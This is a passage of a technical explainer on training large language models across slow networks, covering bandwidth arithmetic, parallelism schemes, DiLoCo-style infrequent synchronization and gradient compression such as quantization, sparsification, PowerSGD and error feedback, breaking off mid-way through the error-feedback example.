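# Training large AI models over slow networks, and what it means for training costs

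## Why training needs fast networks, and how much bandwidth a run needs

Distributed training means training one AI model on many computers at once. Every large language model needs it, because a single chip would take decades to train one and could not hold the model in its memory. It normally happens in a data center, where thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) sit in neighboring racks and exchange data over very fast links. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained models over much slower networks, with chips in different cities or belonging to different owners. Researchers call this decentralized, geo-distributed or low-communication training, and they use the terms inconsistently.

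Two groups want to train models across separate sites. The first is the largest AI companies, which are running short of places where one site can get enough electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, sketches a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with spare capacity. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, respectively, across several data centers, though neither company has published the distances involved. The second group is small companies and volunteers who want to pool hardware that none of them could afford to put in one building.

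"Slow network" can mean dedicated long-distance fiber between data centers, for a company like Google, or an ordinary internet connection, for a volunteer. The fiber has enormous capacity, but it adds delay, and a whole site has to share it. A single pair of these fibers carries nearly a million times as much data as a home connection can upload, so a method that works on dedicated fiber may be unworkable over a home connection.

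### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training searches for good parameter values in small steps.

In each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, often several million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It runs the model forward over the batch and measures how wrong the predictions were. Then it works backward through the model's layers to compute the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, used to change the model so that its error on that batch falls. Finally, the optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, adjusts every parameter a little. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, with a new batch.

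This procedure needs a fast network for two reasons. First, the gradient contains one number for each parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters produces 72 billion new numbers at every step. Second, the steps run one after another, and there are often hundreds of thousands of them. A delay of one second per step adds more than two days to a run of 200,000 steps.

### How chips divide the work

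The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each participant (a person, company or site that supplies computers) holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The participants then exchange and average their gradients, and each applies the same change to its replica. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one large computer had processed the whole batch. Without the exchange, the replicas would diverge. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that all the chips normally have to sit in one place because this exchange happens at every step.

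Engineers call the averaging operation an all-reduce. Each participant contributes a list of numbers and gets back the sum or average of all the lists. If each participant sent its whole gradient to all the others, it would have to send more data as more participants joined. Arranging the participants in a ring avoids this. Each one cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are participants and passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum on. After almost a full trip around the ring, each participant holds the finished total for one piece, and another such trip distributes the totals to everyone. In all, each participant sends just under twice the gradient's size in data, however many participants there are.

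Data parallelism requires each participant to hold the whole model. When the model is too big for one chip, model parallelism splits it across several. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main ways to split it. Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer. The chips must combine their partial results after each layer, many times per step, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few whole layers, and each chip communicates only with its neighbors in the pipeline. It sends its output (the "activations") to the chip with the next layers and receives the matching gradients back.

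Large runs combine all of these forms of parallelism, and choose where to use each one according to the speed of the links. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, tensor parallelism stays within a zone of a data center building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. The longest links can handle the exchange of full gradients because each chip needs that exchange only about twice per step, and most of it can happen while the chip is still computing. A pipeline across buildings would send hundreds of messages back and forth in the same time. In Meta's run on 100,000 GPUs, 11.3% of all traffic crossed between buildings.

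Mixture-of-experts models are an important exception to that ordering. They contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts"), but each token uses only a few, so the gradient is very long compared with the computing required. Li and colleagues trained such a model with 128 experts on 128 GPUs in two clusters joined by a narrow link. Training was 49% faster with the pipeline running across that link than with data parallelism running across it.

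### How fast the links are

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, gives the speed of links inside a rack in gigabytes per second (GB/s) and adds both directions together. Network engineers count bits (eight to a byte) in one direction only. Figures from here on are one-way and in bits unless marked otherwise: megabits (Mb, a million), gigabits (Gb, a billion) and terabits (Tb, a trillion).

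Inside a server or a rack, chips exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection. NVIDIA lists NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB/s per GPU for its Hopper generation, 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell and 3,600 GB/s for Rubin, the newest. These figures count both directions, so Rubin's bandwidth is 1,800 GB/s, or 14.4 Tb/s, each way. Between servers in the same cluster, NVIDIA lists 800 Gb/s per GPU for Blackwell and 1.6 Tb/s for Rubin, so a Rubin GPU has one-ninth as much bandwidth outside its rack as inside it. Rubin is already shipping. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported $20 billion of sales in its first big quarter.

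For dedicated fiber between data centers, Epoch AI assumes 800 Gb/s per channel and 64 channels per fiber pair, or about 51 Tb/s per pair, and a cable can hold many pairs. The ten-gigawatt design uses about 120 pairs on each route, for a total of 6,000 Tb/s. An average site in that design has about 160,000 GPUs, so an even split gives each GPU about 37 Gb/s, a small fraction of its bandwidth inside the cluster. Existing networks are more limited. Their "oversubscription" is the ratio of the traffic the machines could produce to the traffic the shared link can carry. Li and colleagues put it at about 3 to 8 times between buildings in one region and more than 8 times between regions.

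Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 Mb/s as a typical upload speed for consumers at home.

| Link | Speed, one way | Time to send one gradient of a 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips inside a rack (Rubin) | 14.4 Tb/s per chip | 0.16 seconds |
| Servers inside a cluster (Rubin) | 1.6 Tb/s per chip | 1.4 seconds |
| Data centers on dedicated fiber | 51 Tb/s per fiber pair, shared by a site | 0.05 seconds, plus travel time |
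| Home connection | 60 Mb/s upload | 10.7 hours |

The times assume 32 bits per number and a link that carries nothing else. The speed for dedicated fiber is for a whole fiber pair, while the speeds inside the data center are for a single chip. That difference is the only reason fiber looks fastest in the table.

### Delay, and what distance adds

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second, and latency is the time a bit takes to reach the other end. Adding fiber increases bandwidth, but it can't reduce latency below the time light takes to travel through the fiber, which is about 5 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) per kilometer.

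Whether bandwidth or latency matters more depends on the size of the message. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, the sites exchange the gradient of a hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model about every 4.8 seconds. Each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, of which 24 are travel time around a 4,800-kilometer network and the rest is the time needed to put the data onto the fiber. With tensor parallelism, chips exchange many small messages and sit idle until each one arrives, so a few milliseconds of travel time per message would make training impractically slow.

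Latency usually matters little when a training run exchanges full gradients over an ordinary internet connection, because a delay of a tenth of a second is negligible next to a ten-hour transfer. It matters more on dedicated fiber, partly because it interacts with other factors.

One of these is the network card. Li and colleagues give the example of an NVIDIA card that can keep track of at most 512 packets in flight per connection when it spreads them over several routes. That is about 2 megabytes. If the link has a latency of one millisecond, the connection tops out at 16 Gb/s, however much fiber is in the ground. (Opening several connections at once helps, up to a point.)

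Latency slows training much more when packets are lost. On Meta's routes between regions, the loss rate is more than 20 times the rate inside a building. The standard recovery method on these networks re-sends the lost packet and everything after it. The sender learns of the loss only after a signal has had time to come back, so each loss causes a longer delay on a long link. Li and colleagues simulated the 100,000-GPU job and raised the latency between buildings from 50 to 1,000 µs, roughly the delay of 200 kilometers of fiber. With no packet loss, a step took 7% longer with data parallelism between the buildings and 10% longer with a pipeline between them. With a loss rate of 0.02%, the same increase in latency made a step 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with the pipeline. These results are simulated, but Meta also uses the simulator in production.

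Long-distance fiber may be more reliable than training needs. Operators design these links to be free of errors 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of errors a year. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that train separately and synchronize only occasionally, and let them miss some of the synchronizations. Missing 2% of them, which would be about a week's worth in a year, raised the final error by 0.8%, give or take 1.3%, so the true effect may well be zero. But a few bits had to arrive intact. These encode the scale factors the receiver needs to read a whole block of numbers, and in one run, corrupting one in a million of those bits ruined the training. Reddy's main test used a toy model with 22,000 parameters, and the language model had only 70 million, so the results are not a sufficient basis for buying fiber. They do suggest that short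 outages are a much smaller problem than silent corruption.

### The arithmetic

Three formulas cover most of what follows.

- Payload = parameters × bits per parameter
- Transfer time = payload ÷ bandwidth
- Compute utilization = compute time ÷ (compute time + waiting time)

The payload is the number of bits that one participant sends in one synchronization. Compute utilization is the share of time that chips spend computing rather than waiting for communication. In the simplest case, chips stop computing during each exchange, so the waiting time equals the transfer time. For large payloads, latency is small enough to ignore.

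Epoch AI applies this arithmetic to DeepSeek v3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to show that the plain method is unworkable on a home connection.

1. The payload is 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 21.5 trillion bits.
2. Each participant has to send its gradient and receive the average, so the payload counts twice: 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 Mb/s this takes about 716,000 seconds, a little over 8 days. That is one update.
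4. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 63 million tokens per batch, this makes about 235,000 updates.
5. 235,000 updates at 8 days each come to about 1.9 million days, or roughly 5,000 years.

The estimate of 5,000 years is rough. Counting only the upload, which is usually slower than the download on home connections, would halve it. But the estimate leaves out computing time, and it undercounts the updates because it uses DeepSeek's largest batch size, 63 million tokens, rather than the average. These corrections matter little when training would take thousands of times too long. By the same calculation, if each synchronization may take ten minutes, a home connection could handle a model of at most about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

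### A running example

A less extreme case is useful for measuring what each method gains. Its numbers come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model with 72 billion parameters over the open internet. Each participant had a server with at least eight Blackwell GPUs, far more powerful than any home computer, but its connection was not much better than a home one, at 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. Participants did 30 training steps in 20 minutes, so each step took 40 seconds of computing.

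Suppose that these participants had used ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange after every step. Counting uploads only:

- Payload: 72 billion × 32 bits = 2.3 trillion bits, or 288 gigabytes
- Transfer time: 2.3 trillion bits ÷ 110 Mb/s ≈ 20,900 seconds, or about 5.8 hours
- Compute utilization: 40 ÷ (40 + 20,900) ≈ 0.2%

For each minute of computing, the GPUs would sit idle for almost nine hours. A run of 100,000 steps would take 66 years, including 46 days of computing.

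This estimate understates the communication time. Downloading the average at 500 Mb/s would add another 1.3 hours per step, and in a ring all-reduce each participant would upload nearly twice as much. The estimate counts only uploads because they are enough to show the problem and keep the arithmetic simple.

For the run to reach 50% utilization, the transfer can take no longer than the computing, 40 seconds, which requires about 58 Gb/s. For 95%, it can take only 2.1 seconds, which requires 1.1 Tb/s, or 10,000 times what the participants had. A real data center needs less because it sends the gradient of each layer as soon as it is ready, while the chips are still working on the remaining layers. Douillard and colleagues simulated ordinary data parallelism between sites and found that it needs 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s to reach 95% utilization for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters.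 The exact figure depends on how fast the chips finish a step, but it is in the hundreds of gigabits per second, at least a thousand times what an ordinary internet connection provides.

### The square-cube law

For some ways of dividing the work, larger models make slow networks less of a problem. Ryabinin and colleagues named this the "square-cube law" of distributed training, after the principle in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

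Ryabinin and colleagues base their argument on a simplified pipeline in which each stage multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers and sends the result to the next stage. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, while the result contains n² numbers. Doubling n therefore requires eight times the computing but only four times the data transfer, so the network has twice as long to send each bit. Real language models behave similarly. Doubling the width of the layers (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) quadruples the computing in most of the model but only doubles the activations that pass between stages. They found that with wide enough layers, a pipeline can run at full speed on a few hundred Mb/s.

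In principle the law covers tensor parallelism too, but at 500 Mb/s the layers would have to be more than 65,536 units wide to break even. The model in the running example has a width of 8,192.

The law does not help data parallelism, as Ryabinin and colleagues point out, because participants send gradients, and the size of the gradient grows with the number of parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which is the rule behind Epoch AI's estimate that training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²² operations. In one step, a participant therefore performs about 6 × parameters × tokens operations and sends 32 × parameters bits. The number of parameters cancels out when we divide operations by bits. In the running example, each participant handles about 393,000 tokens per step, which gives about 74,000 operations per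 bit sent, whatever the model's size.

Douillard and colleagues cite the square-cube law for their own variant of data parallelism, which exchanges data in the background, and report that the bandwidth it needs can fall as models grow. But in the same simulation, ordinary data parallelism needed three times as much bandwidth for the largest model as for the smallest.

Processing more tokens per exchange reduces the bandwidth a run needs. Larger batches do this, but past a "critical" batch size, as Epoch AI notes, extra text in the same batch improves the update very little. With the 20 participants of the real 72-billion-parameter run, a batch is about 8 million tokens. Making up a factor of 10,000 through batch size alone would take batches of 79 billion tokens, which would use up the 1.1 trillion tokens of training text in 14 updates, too few to train a language model. The participants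 therefore have to let their replicas take many steps between exchanges, as a method called DiLoCo does, or send far fewer than 32 bits per parameter, or both.

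## Synchronizing less often

The simplest way to reduce the bandwidth a run needs is to exchange data less often. Each participant trains its replica alone for H steps, where H is called the synchronization interval, then combines its changes with everyone else's. Each exchange is as large as before, but there are H times fewer of them.

### Origins

The idea comes from training models on phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, a way to learn from the text and photos on people's mobile devices without copying this private data to a data center. Each device takes several training steps on its own data, and a server averages the resulting models. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients at every step.

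Outside the privacy setting, researchers call the same procedure local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain optimizer that subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that local SGD can learn as fast as ordinary data parallelism while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, or roughly 300 for 100,000 steps. But the proof covers only convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

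Most later work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) kept the structure of federated averaging and replaced both optimizers. Others had already tried its outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, but on a small one-layer model with two replicas that synchronized every 20 steps. DiLoCo used up to 64 replicas and usually synchronized them every 500 steps.

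### The algorithm

Write θ for the shared parameters at the last synchronization and θᵢ for the parameters of replica i. One round goes as follows.

1. **Copy.** Every replica starts from the shared parameters: θᵢ ← θ.
2. **Train alone.** Each replica takes H inner steps on its own data with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Each step is θᵢ ← θᵢ − η(m/√v + λθᵢ). Here η is the inner learning rate, and the small term λθᵢ keeps parameters from growing too large.
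3. **Measure the change.** Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is the old value minus the new one, so subtracting it moves the model forward, as with a real gradient.
4. **Average.** The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and compute the mean, Δ. This is the only communication in the round.
5. **Take an outer step.** The outer optimizer updates a running total of past pseudo-gradients, u ← βu + Δ, and then the shared parameters, θ ← θ − α(βu + Δ).

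The outer learning rate α is 0.7 and the outer momentum β is 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 0, the last line reduces to θ ← θ − Δ, which sets θ to the average of the replicas, so the method is federated averaging. With H = 1 and plain SGD as both optimizers, the method is ordinary data parallelism.

Each replica keeps its own m and v from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing these too, which tripled the data sent and brought no significant improvement.

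The method needs extra memory for the shared parameters θ, which a replica uses to compute its change, and the running total u. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) lists the same two requirements for a version with a single replica. Each is a list as long as the model and takes 288 gigabytes in the running example, so a participant that does its own outer step needs 576 gigabytes of extra memory. The lists can be kept outside GPU memory because they are used only once per round. In the 2023 experiments, the outer step ran on a server without GPUs.

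### A toy case

Take a model with two parameters, x and y, and two replicas, A and B. The best value of both parameters for the data as a whole is 0, and both start at 10. The replicas see different data, though: A's data favor x = −2 and B's favor x = 2. They agree about y. Suppose that H inner steps take a replica 10% of the way to its own best x, but only 1% of the way to the best y. (These are plain gradient steps. AdamW would make the arithmetic messier.)

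In the first round, A goes from (10, 10) to (8.8, 9.9) and B goes to (9.2, 9.9). Their pseudo-gradients are (1.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1). Averaging them cancels the difference in x and gives (1.0, 0.1). Plain averaging would put the shared model at (9.0, 9.9). In DiLoCo, the running total so far is just the mean, so the step is 0.7 × (0.9 + 1) = 1.33 times the mean, which moves the shared model to (8.67, 9.87).

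In the second round, the mean pseudo-gradient for x is 0.867, and the running total is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.867 = 1.767. The outer step is 0.7 × (0.9 × 1.767 + 0.867) = 1.72, about twice the distance the replicas moved. After that, the gap between the two methods grows quickly.

| Rounds | x, plain averaging | x, DiLoCo | y, plain averaging | y, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.90 | 9.87 |
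| 2 | 8.10 | 6.95 | 9.80 | 9.68 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 1.20 | 9.51 | 8.86 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 8.18 | 3.07 |

Momentum mainly helps y, the parameter that was moving slowly. It makes little difference to x in the end, since x reaches its target early but overshoots to −3.7 by round 10 and has to come back.

### Why momentum beats plain averaging

When the pseudo-gradient for a parameter stays the same from round to round, the running total builds up to ten times its size and the outer step to seven times, so momentum amplifies slow, steady progress. Multiplying the average by seven without momentum would overshoot for parameters that reach their best value within a single round. It would carry them past that value by six times the distance they needed to move, and the next round would overshoot even further. With momentum, changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel in the running total.

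*Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact stability limit for bowl-shaped problems without noise. If a round removes a fraction f of the remaining error, training is stable as long as α × f is below 2(1 + β)/(1 + 2β). For β = 0.9 the limit is 1.36, so α = 0.7 is stable even when f = 1. Without momentum (β = 0) the limit is 2, so training with α = 7 becomes unstable once f exceeds 0.29.

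Douillard and colleagues tuned several outer optimizers and found that plain SGD and Adam (a close relative of AdamW) performed poorly compared with Nesterov momentum. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) gives theoretical results consistent with this finding. It shows that the outer learning rate should sometimes be above 1 and that acceleration in the outer step reduces the number of communication rounds needed.

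*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers on outer momentum, from models with 178 million parameters. With eight replicas, the final loss (the model's average prediction error) was 2.950 with outer momentum and 2.990 without it. With 128 replicas, it was 3.355 with momentum and 3.601 without. Momentum helped even with one replica, where there is nothing to average. The loss was then 2.869, slightly below the 2.881 from ordinary AdamW training. So part of DiLoCo's strength is that the outer step improves on AdamW even without communication between replicas.

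### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. In the main experiment, they first trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then trained for another 64,000 steps each, synchronizing every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. To make the test harder, they sorted the text by topic and gave each replica a different part.

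They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Exchanges | Training steps in sequence | Computing and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | none | 64,000 | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times larger | 64,000 | 64,000 | 8× | 15.30 |
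| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 128 | 64,000 | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | none | 512,000 | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo performed better than data parallelism with the same amount of computation and one five-hundredth as many exchanges. A single replica that did the same amount of computation sequentially (last row) performed better than DiLoCo, but took eight times as long.

DiLoCo's win over data parallelism is somewhat doubtful, because Douillard and colleagues searched over settings for the outer optimizer but list only one inner learning rate, and a batch eight times larger usually works best with a higher one. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned both methods thoroughly at five model sizes, with an interval of 30 steps, and DiLoCo with eight replicas ended with a loss 1.5% to 2.8% above data parallelism's. The gap tends to widen with more replicas and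 narrow with larger models, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found. Even so, the increase in loss is small given how much less DiLoCo communicates.

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication, reproduced the basic result with the same model size, eight replicas and 500 steps between synchronizations. Its DiLoCo run matched the large-batch baseline only at the end, at step 88,000, while the original had matched its baseline by about step 64,000.

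### Choosing the interval

Doubling H halves the communication but gives the replicas longer to drift apart, and averaging models that have drifted far may produce a poor model. This never happens in the toy case, because its error surface is a bowl. In a real network, averaging works only while the replicas stay in the same region of low error. Starting each round from the same parameters helps keep them there.

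Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing at intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps. Lengthening the interval from 50 to 1,000 steps cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by 2.9%. They settled on 500 steps because shorter intervals improved perplexity very little.

Horoi and colleagues used shorter intervals and still saw a larger effect. Their 178-million-parameter runs, with eight replicas, had only about 6,800 steps.

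| Interval H | Synchronizations in the run | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (data parallelism) | 6,800 | 2.881 |
| 30 | 226 | 2.950 |
| 60 | 113 | 2.957 |
| 120 | 57 | 2.976 |
| 240 | 28 | 3.008 |

Each doubling of the interval raises the loss more than the one before. Going from 30 to 240 steps raises it by 0.058, or 6% in perplexity, which is twice the rise Douillard and colleagues saw for a larger increase in the interval. The likely reason is the number of outer steps. At H = 1,000 the 2023 run still had 64 of them and started from a partly trained model, while a run from scratch with 28 outer steps gives the outer momentum very little time to work. If that is right, an interval of 500 won't suit every run, and a long run can use a longer interval than a short one. Real runs over the internet have used shorter intervals. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, used 100 steps, and the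 run behind the running example used 30.

Each pseudo-gradient also contains noise, because it depends on which batches the replica happened to draw, and this noise can build up from round to round. In the bowl-shaped problems that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, the batch size on each replica determines whether a longer interval eventually makes training more stable or less. If batches are too small, the number of replicas needed to average out the noise can grow exponentially with H. Training also tolerates less noise when outer momentum is higher. Sharma and colleagues note that *SNOO* (2025), which applies the same outer step to a single replica, reported that a momentum of 0.9 was more sensitive to the interval than lower values.

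Drift also makes the loss curve harder to read. Between synchronizations there is no single model to test, only several replicas that have diverged. Thérien and colleagues therefore count only losses measured at synchronization points, and smooth them over the last five or six. Longer separations show up as spikes in the curve. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded pseudo-gradients, so that some replicas trained alone for another 500 steps, perplexity jumped and then recovered. Discarding half of them raised the final perplexity by only 2.1% compared with discarding none.

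The replicas moved further apart when the intervals between synchronizations were longer, but their pseudo-gradients pointed in more similar directions. Douillard and colleagues suggest that the noise of individual batches averages out over many steps, leaving the direction that all the replicas share.

### A different inner optimizer

Thérien and colleagues suspected that AdamW was part of the problem with many replicas, and replaced it with Muon, a newer optimizer. They call the combination MuLoCo.

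Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables called weight matrices. A change to one of these tables can be broken down into independent directions, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. AdamW scales the change to each number separately, while Muon treats the table as a whole and gives all the directions roughly equal strength at every step.

This matters because a pseudo-gradient is the sum of many inner steps. AdamW's steps vary in size from replica to replica, so some count for more than others. When the replicas average their changes, many of the directions partly cancel. To measure this, Thérien and colleagues took checkpoints of a 416-million-parameter model and continued training for 30 steps with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 replicas. At every number of replicas, the averaged pseudo-gradient stayed closer to a single replica's with Muon than with AdamW. They don't claim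 to have proved that this causes the better results.

MuLoCo gets better results than DiLoCo, at least up to 3.1 billion parameters. At that size, with 16 replicas and H = 30, MuLoCo reached a loss of 2.165 and DiLoCo 2.215. Some of the difference is due to Muon being a better optimizer, so it is fairer to compare each method with data parallelism using the same optimizer. On that comparison, MuLoCo was 1.7% worse and DiLoCo 3.3% worse. MuLoCo's advantage stayed about the same at all synchronization intervals from 15 to 240 steps. Its steps took 1% longer, but Muon saves some memory because it keeps one running average per parameter, while AdamW keeps two.

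The results are less clear at 15 billion parameters. Thérien and colleagues, who had to extrapolate the settings from smaller models, report two sets of final losses for 16 replicas. MuLoCo has the lower loss in one (1.902 against 1.910 for DiLoCo), and DiLoCo has the lower loss in the other (1.906 against 1.917 for MuLoCo). Given the mixed results and the extrapolated settings, it's safest to consider the two methods tied on quality.

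MuLoCo also tolerates larger batches, so a run needs fewer steps and fewer exchanges. On a slow network, this may be the more important advantage. Thérien and colleagues estimate that training the 15-billion-parameter model over a 10 Gb/s network would take 18 hours with MuLoCo, 36 with DiLoCo, and 504 with Muon and ordinary data parallelism. They assume that the number of GPUs grows with the batch size.

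### Merging the replicas differently

Horoi and colleagues kept DiLoCo's inner steps and changed the averaging. They noticed that its outer step closely resembles model merging, which combines several versions of a model, each trained further for a different task, into one. In both methods, changes from different versions interfere with each other, and researchers have invented many merging rules to reduce the interference.

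They tried five of these rules in place of plain averaging, without outer momentum, on the 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas. TIES and DARE, which drop some of the changes, gave losses of 2.997 and 2.993, no better than the 2.990 of plain averaging. TSV-M was much worse, at 3.160. Iso-C did best, at 2.929, ahead of its more elaborate variant Iso-CTS, at 2.986. Iso-C combines the changes as usual and then, for each weight matrix, sets the strengths of all the directions in the combined change to their average. Muon does something similar, but at every inner step instead of once per round.

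Adding Nesterov momentum to Iso-C gives IsoLoCo, which reached a loss of 2.889. The correction comes after the averaging, so it adds computation but no communication. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the dominant directions. Doing only that gave a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.931 for only strengthening the weak ones.

IsoLoCo helps most with many replicas. With 128 replicas, its loss was 9.7% above that of data parallelism, compared with 16.5% for DiLoCo. With 32 or more, combining IsoLoCo with Muon gave the lowest loss. But the improvement over DiLoCo was smaller for the larger model. With eight replicas, it was 2.4% at 512 million parameters and 1.2% at one billion, the largest size tested. The improvement also shrinks as the interval between synchronizations grows, from 0.061 at H = 30 to 0.017 at H = 240. IsoLoCo therefore makes it easier to add replicas, but helps much less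 with synchronizing very rarely.

### What it does for the running example

With H = 30, each participant computes for 30 × 40 = 1,200 seconds and then uploads its pseudo-gradient, which still takes about 20,900 seconds. Compute utilization is 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 20,900), or about 5%, up from 0.2%. A run of 100,000 steps would take 2.3 years instead of 66, which is still not practical.

A longer interval helps up to a point. With H = 500, utilization reaches 49%. Reaching 95% would require an interval of about 10,000 steps, or more than four and a half days of computing between exchanges. The whole run would then have only ten outer steps, and the longest interval in any of these experiments was 2,000 steps.

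Lidin and colleagues kept H at 30 and still reached 94.5%. Each exchange took their participants about 70 seconds, 1/300 of the time the upload alone would take here, because they also sent far fewer bits.

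## Sending fewer bits at each synchronization

Even when synchronizing only every 30 steps, a participant in the running example spends 5.8 hours uploading for every 20 minutes of computing. It can shorten the message in three ways: use fewer bits for each number (quantization), send only some of the numbers (sparsification), or approximate each weight matrix with a few rows and columns (low-rank compression). All three lose information. Error feedback recovers much of the lost information by saving what the compression left out and adding it to a later message.

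### Quantization

A pseudo-gradient of four numbers, such as 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.7, takes 128 bits at 32 bits per number. Two bits can distinguish four levels, for example −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. If the sender rounds each number to the nearest level, the receiver gets 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, and the message takes 8 bits. The sender also has to transmit the list of levels, but one list can serve a whole weight matrix.

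Pseudo-gradients tolerate this rounding well. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits per number, and Streaming DiLoCo sends 4. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 512 million parameters using a method called SparseLoCo. The loss was 2.70 with 2 bits, the same as with 32, but 4.79 with 1 bit, so that run essentially failed.

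Going from 32 bits to 2 shortens the message by a factor of 16. In the running example, this would cut the upload to about 1,300 seconds and raise utilization to 48%.

### Sparsification

Top-k sparsification sends only the k numbers with the largest absolute values, and the receiver treats the rest as zero. With k = 1, the sender in the example above transmits 0.9 and its position. A position among four numbers takes 2 bits, but a position among 72 billion takes 37, far more than a quantized value takes.

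The sender's choice of numbers affects the loss. When Sarfi and colleagues sent a random 3.12% of the numbers instead of the largest 3.12%, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98.

### Low-rank compression

Suppose part of a gradient is a table with the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9). Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the sender can transmit six numbers instead of nine: that row and the multipliers 2, 1 and 3. For an 8,192 by 8,192 table, the row and its multipliers contain 4,096 times fewer numbers than the whole table. Real gradients aren't this regular, so a low-rank method approximates them with a sum of several such tables, and the number of tables in the sum is the rank.

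Finding the best patterns exactly is slow. In *PowerSGD*, Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019) report that the exact calculation took 673 milliseconds per step, while a complete step of their approximate method took 105 milliseconds, including communication among 16 GPUs. In this method, each participant multiplies its gradient table M by a thin table Q left over from the previous step. The participants average the results and make the columns perpendicular to one another, which gives P. Each participant then computes a new Q from M and P, and they average the new Qs too. Multiplying P by the averaged Q, with Q's rows and columns swapped, approximates the average gradient. One pass is accurate enough because the average gradient changes slowly from step to step.

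An image classifier trained with PowerSGD at rank 2 reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 94.3% without compression, while sending 136 times less data. Language models need a higher rank. When Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) tried PowerSGD on a 300-million-parameter language model in *DeMo*, ranks below 16 did substantial damage. They settled on rank 32, which reduced the data sent by a factor of only 26.

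### Error feedback

Top-k ignores any number that is always small, even if it always keeps the same sign. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and a participant sends only the gradient with the larger absolute value at each step. The gradient for a flips between 1 and −1, which is mostly noise, while the gradient for b is always 0.3. Without error feedback, the participant sends a's gradient every time and b never changes. With error feedback, the steps go as follows.

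| Step | Gradient (a, b) | Gradient plus leftover | Sent | New leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | a: 1 | (0, 0.3) |
| 2 | (−1, 0.3) | (−1, 0.6) | a: −1 | (0, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.9) | a: 1 | (0, 0.9) |
| 4 | (−1, 0.3) | (−1, 1.2) | b: 1.2 | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | b: 0.3 | (0, 0) |

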